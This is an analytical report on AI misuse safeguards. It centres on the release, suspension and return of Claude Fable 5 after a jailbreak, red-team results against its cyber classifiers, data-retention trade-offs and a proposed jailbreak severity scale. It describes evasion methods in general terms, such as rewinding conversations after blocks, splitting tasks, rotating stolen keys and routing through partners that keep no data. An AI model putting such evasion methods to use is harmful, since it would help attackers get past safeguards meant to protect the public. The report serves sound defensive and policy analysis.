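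A red team on the live system is a harder test, because its members change their behaviour to avoid detection. If the developer enforces bans during the test, it can record when it first notices each red-teamer, how much of the task they have finished by then and how soon they return after a ban. The main test that Clymer and colleagues propose does not enforce bans. OpenAI's two-day enforcement test for ChatGPT agent came closest to this kind of test, but its red-teamers were not trying to look like ordinary customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published a detection rate from planted accounts or from a red team that was trying to stay hidden.

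Victims' reports could be used to check a company's monitoring without relying on the company to imagine how its model might be misused. Investigators could collect a sample of attacks that used the company's model and ask which of them it had already flagged. The NCSC says that organisations in several sectors are reporting attacks by AI agents, so there are reports to draw on. But victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used, and those who never notice a break-in cannot report it. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic alerted the victims rather than learning of the attacks from them.

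Anthropic learned of two of the nine influence operations in its 2026 report from outside tips, which exposed some gaps in its monitoring. A research group alerted it to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. These counts don't show what share of operations Anthropic detects by itself, because it chose which cases to publish and nobody knows how many operations both it and outsiders missed.

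Companies could use such tips to estimate their detection rates. Suppose OpenAI identifies 30 attackers who also used Claude, and Anthropic had flagged 12 of them before receiving the list. Anthropic's detection rate for that group would be 40%. Its rate for attackers in general would probably be lower, because careless attackers are easier for both companies to notice. AI companies already exchange leads, so they would mainly need to record whether the recipient had flagged the attacker first. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published such a figure.

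A developer can also search its own records again with better tools. Anthropic did something like this when it examined 30 days of activity associated with the institutions of adversarial states. It found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science but some with worrying potential uses. It did not report how many of these its routine monitoring had already flagged, which would help to estimate the share that monitoring misses. The search also could not cover institutions that had hidden their identity.

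### Keeping conversations for 30 days

A developer can search old records, or match them to a victim's report, only if it has kept them. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer apps. The change affected businesses with "zero data retention" agreements, under which nobody stores the content afterwards. Anthropic says it needs the records because its classifiers can detect espionage and extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests.

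The covert platform for life scientists provides some evidence for this. It used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking. After Anthropic's bans, those customers kept reaching Claude through partners that also had zero retention.

Keeping conversations for thirty days would cover the three weeks of attacks made with a stolen key and most or all of the activist's month-long campaign, but not a weapons project lasting several months. Anthropic keeps conversations for longer if its systems flag them, but the early steps of such a project may look harmless.

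The retention rule reduces everyone else's privacy. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers may read them in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Still, a company that sends client files or medical records to the model has to trust these controls, and a store of such material is a target for thieves. The law may also require Anthropic to keep some of it for longer than 30 days. Businesses objected that the rule made the best models difficult to use with sensitive information, and by September Anthropic was backing away from it, as Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

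Anthropic's *Covered Models* still lists 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention for their own internal work while Anthropic introduces a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

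This should work well when a thief is using a bank's key, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It will not work if the customer is the one misusing the model or reselling access, so Anthropic has to be careful about who qualifies. It is also weak against attacks that span several customers. The activist in the 2026 report rotated among stolen keys, so each owner would have seen only part of the campaign.

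In August 2026, OpenAI began testing, with early customers, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

A developer could measure how much detection each of these arrangements loses by running the same simulated attacks from planted accounts under 30-day retention, under customer-held storage and with no stored data. If monitoring caught 40 of 50 attacks with retention and 38 without, the developer would have little reason to keep every customer's conversations. If it caught 40 with retention and 15 without, the developer would have a strong case for requiring retention, and its evidence for release would not apply to customers exempt from that requirement.

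## Claude Fable 5: release, suspension and return

Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule on the day it launched Claude Fable 5, the first public version of its most capable class of model. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls after learning of a jailbreak, and Anthropic took the model offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had published an unusual amount of evidence about the safeguards beforehand, so readers can check it against what happened.

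### From restricted access to public release

Anthropic released the first model in this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations in April 2026. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Anthropic had considered existing safeguards insufficient for such a model, yet released a public version less than three months later.

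The early users belonged to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the programme began with 12 American technology and financial companies, which were to fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. About 40 more American software companies soon joined.

With vetted access, a developer has to decide whom to trust rather than which requests are harmful. That became harder as Glasswing grew. The US government approved a list of 111 more organisations that Anthropic had submitted, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic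 quickly cut off a telecommunications company's access when the government asked.

On 9 June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing members with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but keeps the safeguards, was released to the public. The safeguards matter because the model can write working exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into such exploits. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.8, the company's best public model until then, succeeded in 8.8%.

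### Falling back to a weaker model

Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues had tested, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. Anthropic trained these safeguards mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. Software that uses Fable 5 through the API gets a refusal with a reason, unless its developer has turned on the fallback to Opus 4.8. Other classifiers trigger the same responses for biology, chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on building rival frontier models.

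Because of the fallback, a user with a harmful request may still get an answer, but only one as good as Opus 4.8 would give. Anthropic therefore argues that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 already did. In one test of exploit writing, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but on average only after 27 turns of work. In another internal test, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but The Hacker News (2026) points out that this test did not include attempts to evade the safeguards.

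This argument works only if the weaker model is itself safe enough, because a developer can't make a new model acceptable by falling back to an older one that already poses too much risk. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber safeguards, but Anthropic's automated red-teamer still got it to complete 57% of a set of short hacking tasks.

### The evidence before launch

Anthropic, its contractors and the AI Security Institute all attacked the cyber safeguards before release.

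| Testers | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, but two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| AI Security Institute | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
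| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five more on a published technique | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, but no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not given | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, but no task completed |
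| Unnamed partner | Fable 5's final safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5% of tasks completed |

Anthropic chose target tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a tester's failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. The automated red-teamer could rewind a conversation after a block and split a task into smaller pieces, as a real attacker might. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 5% with Fable 5, which is strong evidence of improvement.

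The bounties are weaker evidence than they seem. The 1,000 hours Anthropic cited at launch come from the public bounty, in which people attacked Opus 4.8. The classifier was the same one used on Fable 5, but the probe was different because each probe must be trained for a particular model. Anthropic acknowledges this in the system card but left it out of the launch announcement.

The public bounty's figures also imply an average of 36 seconds per attempt. Participants had no API access, so they could not run highly automated attacks, and most attempts were probably quick variations typed by hand. If submissions to the private bounty took as long on average, people spent only about 20 hours attacking Fable 5. Anthropic did not publish the actual time, which may be much higher because one submission could represent a long session. By the 3/*N* rule, 20 hours without a success would rule out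 very little.

The AI Security Institute's results are the most worrying. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete long attacks reliably, but they were still improving the method when Anthropic launched the model. The institute warned against judging Fable 5's robustness by how long this took, because it had a short testing window and had to adapt its methods to long agent tasks.

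None of the 30 public jailbreaks the unnamed partner tried had produced answers to harmful single requests. The institute took only hours to develop a new jailbreak that did.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It did not claim that they would last indefinitely, and it promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. That is a modest standard for a model that would be on sale for months, and the institute's testers had been attacking it for only about two days. Anthropic would have had a much better basis for its decision if it had waited another week or two for them to finish, because it would then have known whether the partial jailbreak could become a universal one.

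### From launch to suspension

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| By 11 June | A pseudonymous researcher claims to have jailbroken Fable 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells officials about a different jailbreak |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some American organisations |
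| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

Anthropic disputed the first claim after examining the researcher's examples. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous content. That is mildly reassuring, but such a review can miss a jailbreak that makes harmful requests look ordinary.

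The second jailbreak came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and an early member of Glasswing. Its researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon notified Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

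Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. According to Herrera and Nolan, the government demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models. The differences matter because the government's main complaint was that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

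The formal letter, which arrived shortly after 5 p.m., required government approval before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving a foreign national access inside the United States as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they need nationality checks.

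### The government's concern

The government has publicly explained little of its reasoning. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that the company had at first received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler later declined to confirm or deny a press report on Jassy's role when a member of Congress asked him about it, S&P Global reported.

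An unnamed official told Axios that the administration did not consider other companies' models to be national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. The official said that models at that level or above would have to go through the administration first. Another unnamed source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that the government would not have acted if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Press accounts said that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build.

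The jailbreak was probably not the only reason for the order. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched, according to the Washington Post, and the dispute over Glasswing's foreign members had damaged trust. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had the model without its cyber safeguards, so they didn't need a jailbreak. It restricted access by nationality, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak. Both features make more sense as a response to foreign access than to weak safeguards.

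A pause of a few days while experts checked the bypass was defensible. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a bypass might have given the public abilities that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release, and officials could not have determined within hours which abilities the method unlocked. On the evidence made public, it is much harder to justify keeping the model offline for nearly three weeks.

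### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow and the vulnerabilities the company had seen as few, minor and already known. The company showed that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

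Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security and a former government adviser, to review Amazon's report. Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune that she concluded the model had done work that defenders need from it every day. She said the jailbreak did not unlock the ability that set the Mythos models apart, which was to find several flaws and link them into an attack without help. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter calling on the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models could review code for flaws in a similar way.

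Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new, but it does not show what the same method could have produced with harder targets. Strong and weak models perform similarly when flaws are easy to find, so the danger in jailbreaking Fable 5 comes from the flaws that weaker models cannot find. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 caused at least a memory-safety crash at 80.0% of about 830 entry points into open-source programs, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

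Anthropic could have measured directly how much of Mythos 5's extra ability the jailbreak exposed. It could have collected, say, 50 flaws that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 misses, and tried Amazon's method on them with Fable 5's safeguards on. The jailbreak would have been as minor as Anthropic said if Fable 5 found two of the 50, and the government would have been right to worry if it found 40. Anthropic says that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison it published covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

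The company also argued that recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak set a standard that would essentially halt new releases if it were applied to all frontier developers. The AI Security Institute's findings support this. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are more serious, in every system whose safeguards it had tested. A government could reasonably set a stricter standard for a more capable model, but it would have to say which failures it would not tolerate, since demanding perfect safeguards amounts to a ban.

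### What the earlier evidence had predicted

Based on the evidence published on launch day, a narrow jailbreak was very likely. The public bounty had produced two in about 1,000 hours. At the same rate, if 1,000 people each spent an hour attacking Fable 5 after launch, the chance of at least one more would be about 86%. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people, so users could plausibly have spent 1,000 hours attacking it in three days.

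The bounty was nevertheless a poor guide to the kind of jailbreak Amazon found. Its tasks involved exploiting vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and worms, and taking over a target system. Amazon's researchers got the model to look for vulnerabilities in code, so a bounty participant who discovered their method might have earned nothing for it. The AI Security Institute chose its own tests and came much closer to predicting the problem. Its first jailbreak, which took only a few hours, covered vulnerability discovery.

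Anthropic had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and Amazon did not find one either. On 30 June, Anthropic reported that expert researchers were still looking for one and had not succeeded. But Fable 5 had been public for less than four days before the suspension, which is far too short a time to show that universal jailbreaks were rare.

One of Anthropic's statements looks wrong in hindsight. The system card's summary says that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", but both Moussouris and Anthropic's own officials described Amazon's method as simple. The statement may hold for universal jailbreaks, or for jailbreaks that unlock a complete attack, but not for every behaviour the classifiers were set to block. A developer should say which kind of failure its evidence covers, because otherwise an easy bypass of an outer precaution can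 be mistaken for a failure of the whole system.

Anthropic replies that Amazon's method only unblocked requests in its "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Such a margin is sensible because some mistakes near the boundary then do no harm, but it also makes the safeguards hard for outsiders to judge. If Anthropic had published before launch a list of the behaviours it considered essential to block, Amazon and the government could have checked the new jailbreak against it. Anthropic published such a list in July, after the suspension.

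The episode also showed that the government's silence before a launch is not approval. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned launch date several times and that it had not objected. Anthropic and the government had apparently never agreed on what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic, Amazon and others have since begun drafting a common scale of jailbreak severity for that purpose.

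### What blocking one technique establishes

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The 99% figure shows that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but it is weak evidence about other jailbreaks. Anthropic trained the classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report, so it was tested against a known attack. Someone could seek the same help by a different method, and the figure would not apply to that method. Anthropic also did not say how many attempts it tested. By the 3/*N* rule, a developer would need about 300 attempts, all blocked, to show that a classifier stops at least 99%, and more if any got through.

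A safeguard that fails 1% of the time could still let through someone who keeps trying. That failure rate is low enough to be useful if monitoring detects the repeated blocked attempts, but not if an attacker can spread them over many accounts.

Moussouris had said that the weakness "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. Anthropic showed that it could block the technique, but she was right that doing so would make the model less useful, since false positives in routine coding went up. Anthropic did not publish how much they rose, so outsiders cannot tell how much ordinary work the fix disrupts to block a method that, by Anthropic's own account, had unlocked nothing dangerous.

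The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the department that had issued the order, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were in place when the department issued the order, and the repair may have done more to settle the dispute than to reduce the risk.

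The new classifier, like any repair, needs to be tested with fresh attacks, by people who are free to alter Amazon's method. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which could supply some of this evidence if Anthropic publishes the results. It has also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and a chance to test repairs independently. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the resulting arrangement a fragile truce.

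### The cost to defenders

At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The Hacker News notes that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so the share of sessions with false positives must be lower. But an average over all users hides the effect on those whose work resembles an attack. Suppose that 2% of sessions involve security work and all of them trigger a fallback, as do 2% of the other sessions. The overall rate would be just under 4%, yet a security company would never get an answer from Fable 5 about security.

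Anthropic's July list divides cyber requests into four groups. Fable 5 is meant to refuse the first two, which are clearly malicious work, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic expects to block the second group until it can better limit access to people it knows to be trustworthy. The third group is low-risk work, including finding flaws that other models can already find, and Anthropic says it still blocks "a large fraction" of this work. The fourth is harmless work, such as debugging and managing security updates, which Anthropic intends to allow.

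The fallback made this less of a problem for defenders. A defender whose request went to Opus 4.8 got the same help as before Fable 5 existed, and could still use the new model for everything else. But defenders did not get the stronger model's help with the requests that fell back. Large companies in Glasswing could get that help, and small security firms usually could not. Small firms therefore faced attackers who might find a jailbreak and use abilities that the firms could not use for defence.

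Biologists had a similar problem because Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology questions. It was no longer confident that its older, narrower classifiers were enough. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. The August change let most of these questions through, but Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the model still would not help with dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need that help must apply for vetted access.

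The suspension also did a different kind of harm, because it took Mythos 5 from organisations that Anthropic had already vetted. Some American organisations waited two weeks to get it back, and others waited longer. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Glasswing members may have been able to return to Mythos Preview. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unfixed as a result of the suspension.

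Whether the suspension reduced the risk depends on how much Amazon's method could have unlocked. If it could reveal only flaws that weaker models also find, attackers lost almost nothing, since they could use those models, and nearly all of the harm fell on defenders. If it could unlock the abilities of Mythos 5, the suspension may have prevented serious attacks. A test on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find would help settle which is true, but neither Anthropic nor the government has published one.

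### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

Anthropic relaxed the cyber safeguards in the next version, Fable 5.1, whose system card came out on 1 September. All users could now look for vulnerabilities in source code, and the classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the highest level on its proposed scale. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and the scale was still a draft.

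Two months after Fable 5 returned with a classifier that blocked one way of finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic was openly allowing much of the same kind of work. This supports its claim that the behaviour had never been very dangerous. It also means that the 99% figure from July should not count as evidence about the later model, whose safeguards had different aims.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, again alongside a Mythos version with the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says strong cyber and biology safeguards make the Fable version suitable for all users. Organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes that Anthropic had recently expanded. This should reduce the number of defenders and scientists whom the classifiers block, but each organisation admitted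 adds accounts without those safeguards that someone could steal or misuse.

The earlier tests are only indirect evidence about Fable 5.2, because the new model needs its own probe and a more capable model may find ways to do harmful work that the old attacks never tried. Anthropic can reuse the target tasks, saved jailbreaks and testers, but to support the new release it needs results from people attacking Fable 5.2 with the public release's safeguards in place. Those results need to include how long the testers searched and how far each jailbreak reached.

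## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic and the US government disagreed in June 2026 about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and they had no common scale for rating it. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

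A scale like this is necessary because jailbreaks will keep appearing. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a commentary on the proposal in the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### Which requests the safeguards should block

How serious a jailbreak is depends on what it unlocks, so Anthropic published the draft together with its list of the four groups of cyber requests.

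| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
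| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, writes that a request can be allowed, monitored or blocked. Anthropic also monitors usage, so it may notice misuse that the classifiers let through.

Some prohibited work has legitimate uses. Defenders regularly practise evading detection, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with it because attackers gain far more. In the high-risk group, a criminal and a professional tester may want the same exploit. The tester has permission from the target's owner, but a classifier usually can't verify that.

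The risk group for vulnerability research depends on what other models can do. A flaw that only Fable 5 can find belongs in the high-risk group, and moves to the low-risk group once widely available models can find it too. This makes sense as a policy, but it is hard for a classifier to apply, because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it.

### The four criteria

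A rater scores the jailbreak on four criteria. The first two describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real harm.

| Criterion | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools or weaker models do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts |
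| Breadth | How many offensive tasks one method works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn a known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

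If capability gain is zero, the rating stops at CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, since an attacker who has to pick out the few correct answers needs the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

Otherwise, the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level, which the rater can raise but not lower. Anthropic says the rater might raise it if the jailbreak revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, would take a long time to fix, or is more dangerous in combination with another unfixed jailbreak.

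### Three examples

In these examples, each criterion is scored from 0 to 4. Totals of 1–4 mean CJS-1, 5–8 mean CJS-2, 9–12 mean CJS-3 and 13–16 mean CJS-4. The cut-offs and scores are invented for illustration.

| | Narrow bypass | Broad method that takes experts days | Broad method anyone can copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 1 | 4 |
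| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-2 | CJS-4 |

The narrow bypass gets the model to point out flaws that weaker public models also find. An attacker gains nothing from it, so the rater stops at the first criterion. If Anthropic's account of Amazon's jailbreak is right, that jailbreak is also a narrow bypass.

The second method gets expert-level help with most kinds of attack, so it scores high on capability gain and breadth. But each use takes experts days of careful prompting, and its discoverers have told only the developer. The third method gives the same help, but it is a block of text posted on social media that works on the first try. Anthropic's examples include a similar method, a publicly shared prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks. Mitchell reports that Anthropic rates that example CJS-4.

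Because the scores are added, a method that is hard to obtain and use can get a moderate rating even if it is very dangerous when a capable group uses it. A state intelligence service, for example, could easily spare experts to work on it for a few days. If monitoring shows that such a group already has the method, the rater should raise the level, since it no longer matters how hard the method is for others to find.

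### Where careful raters could disagree

Suppose another rater thinks the narrow bypass saves experts a little time and gives it 1 for capability gain instead of 0. The other criteria now count, so this rater gives 1 for breadth, because the method works on a few similar flaws, and 3 for ease of weaponization, because the prompts are simple.

Discoverability is harder to score. Two of Anthropic's rules conflict when a method is simple but its discoverer has reported it in confidence. A method that is easy enough to find gets full marks, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The total is therefore either 5 or 9, and the same bypass could be rated CJS-0, CJS-2 or CJS-3.

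Much of this spread comes from a single point of capability gain, which makes all the other scores count at once. Multiplying capability gain by the sum of the other scores would avoid the jump. The bypass would then score at most 8 out of 48, compared with 44 for the method that anyone can copy.

In the second example, raters could disagree about what "takes experts days" means. If experts need days for every attack, the method is hard to weaponize. If they needed days to find the method but can now use it immediately, ease of weaponization rises from 1 to 4, and the rating rises from CJS-2 to CJS-3. The expert hours that the AI Security Institute publishes mostly measure the time spent finding a jailbreak, so they are evidence about discoverability.

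The third example depends on what counts as an existing tool. Suppose a rival model gives the same help, but only after a jailbreak that costs $58, FAR.AI's average for a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5. A rater who counts the jailbroken rival as an existing tool would give zero for capability gain, and the rating would fall from CJS-4 to CJS-0. A rater who compares the model only with rivals whose safeguards are working would leave it at CJS-4. Under the first approach, one badly protected model could make other companies' jailbreaks look harmless.

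Raters will never agree completely, but publishing the four scores and the tools used for comparison would at least show where they differ.

### Matching the response to the rating

A rating would have helped in June only if Anthropic and the government had also agreed on how to respond to it. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which the Washington think tank published while Fable 5 was still offline, recommends that the government match its response to the severity. The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak, followed by correcting the safeguards more widely, limiting access to verified users and cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets improve their security.

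To apply this to Anthropic's scale, a developer could reasonably record CJS-0 findings and patch CJS-1 and CJS-2 jailbreaks without interrupting the service. At CJS-3, it could limit the affected abilities to verified users until the repair had passed fresh tests. At CJS-4, it would stop public access unless a repair was ready almost immediately. The dispute over the narrow bypass would then matter a lot, because the jailbreak would need no repair under one rater's score, while under another's the developer would take abilities away from most users.

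CNAS would also rate jailbreaks differently, by their universality, their depth, the danger of what they unlock, and how widely people can obtain them. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a longer conversation or a long task in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic's framework has no separate score for depth, although depth matters greatly in hacking. The AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 first produced single answers and later some steps of longer attacks, and a depth score would have recorded that progress directly.

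CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, and test it on other companies' models. Trying variants would have been particularly useful in June, when the main uncertainty was what else Amazon's method could unlock.

### Comparison with software vulnerabilities

Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, has a score of 10. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, it lets attackers run almost any code on an affected system.

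Anthropic uses the same flaw to show how a CJS rating changes over time. If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that produced the same answer today would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw. The rating is lower even though Log4Shell is still just as dangerous to a company that has not fixed it. Unlike CVSS, which rates the flaw itself, CJS rates how much the model helps an attacker beyond what is already available.

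CVSS has given people a common way to describe software flaws, but it has been a poor guide to what to fix first. Resilient Cyber points out that it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attack. The US cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS. A newer system estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and Resilient Cyber says that organisations using it can cover the same risk with an eighth of the repair work.

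The CJS criteria also leave out whether anyone is using the jailbreak. AI developers are better placed to find out than most software companies, because the model runs on their own servers and they can search their records for the method. A rating should therefore come with the result of that search, including how far back the records go.

Resilient Cyber also complains that the criteria ignore where the model is running. A jailbroken customer service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's live systems. The developer cannot know every customer's setup, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own use. Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, since most never adjusted CVSS scores.

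### The moving baseline

A jailbreak's severity rating should sometimes fall as other tools improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice, and treating it as an emergency forever would hurt defenders.

But if each jailbreak is compared only with the latest rival models, total risk can grow without any single rating being high. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this "risk creep". Suppose each new flagship model finds 10% more flaws than the best model before it. Jailbreaking any one of them would give attackers only a small gain over the previous model, but after eight releases they could find more than twice as many flaws as at the start. A fixed baseline would show the increase,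 though the Forum warns that using one could hold back careful developers while less careful ones go ahead.

Developers could reduce this problem by rating each jailbreak twice, once against current tools and once against the tools available on a fixed date. The first rating would show how urgently the developer needs to respond, and the second would show how much risk had built up across the industry.

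### Who does the grading

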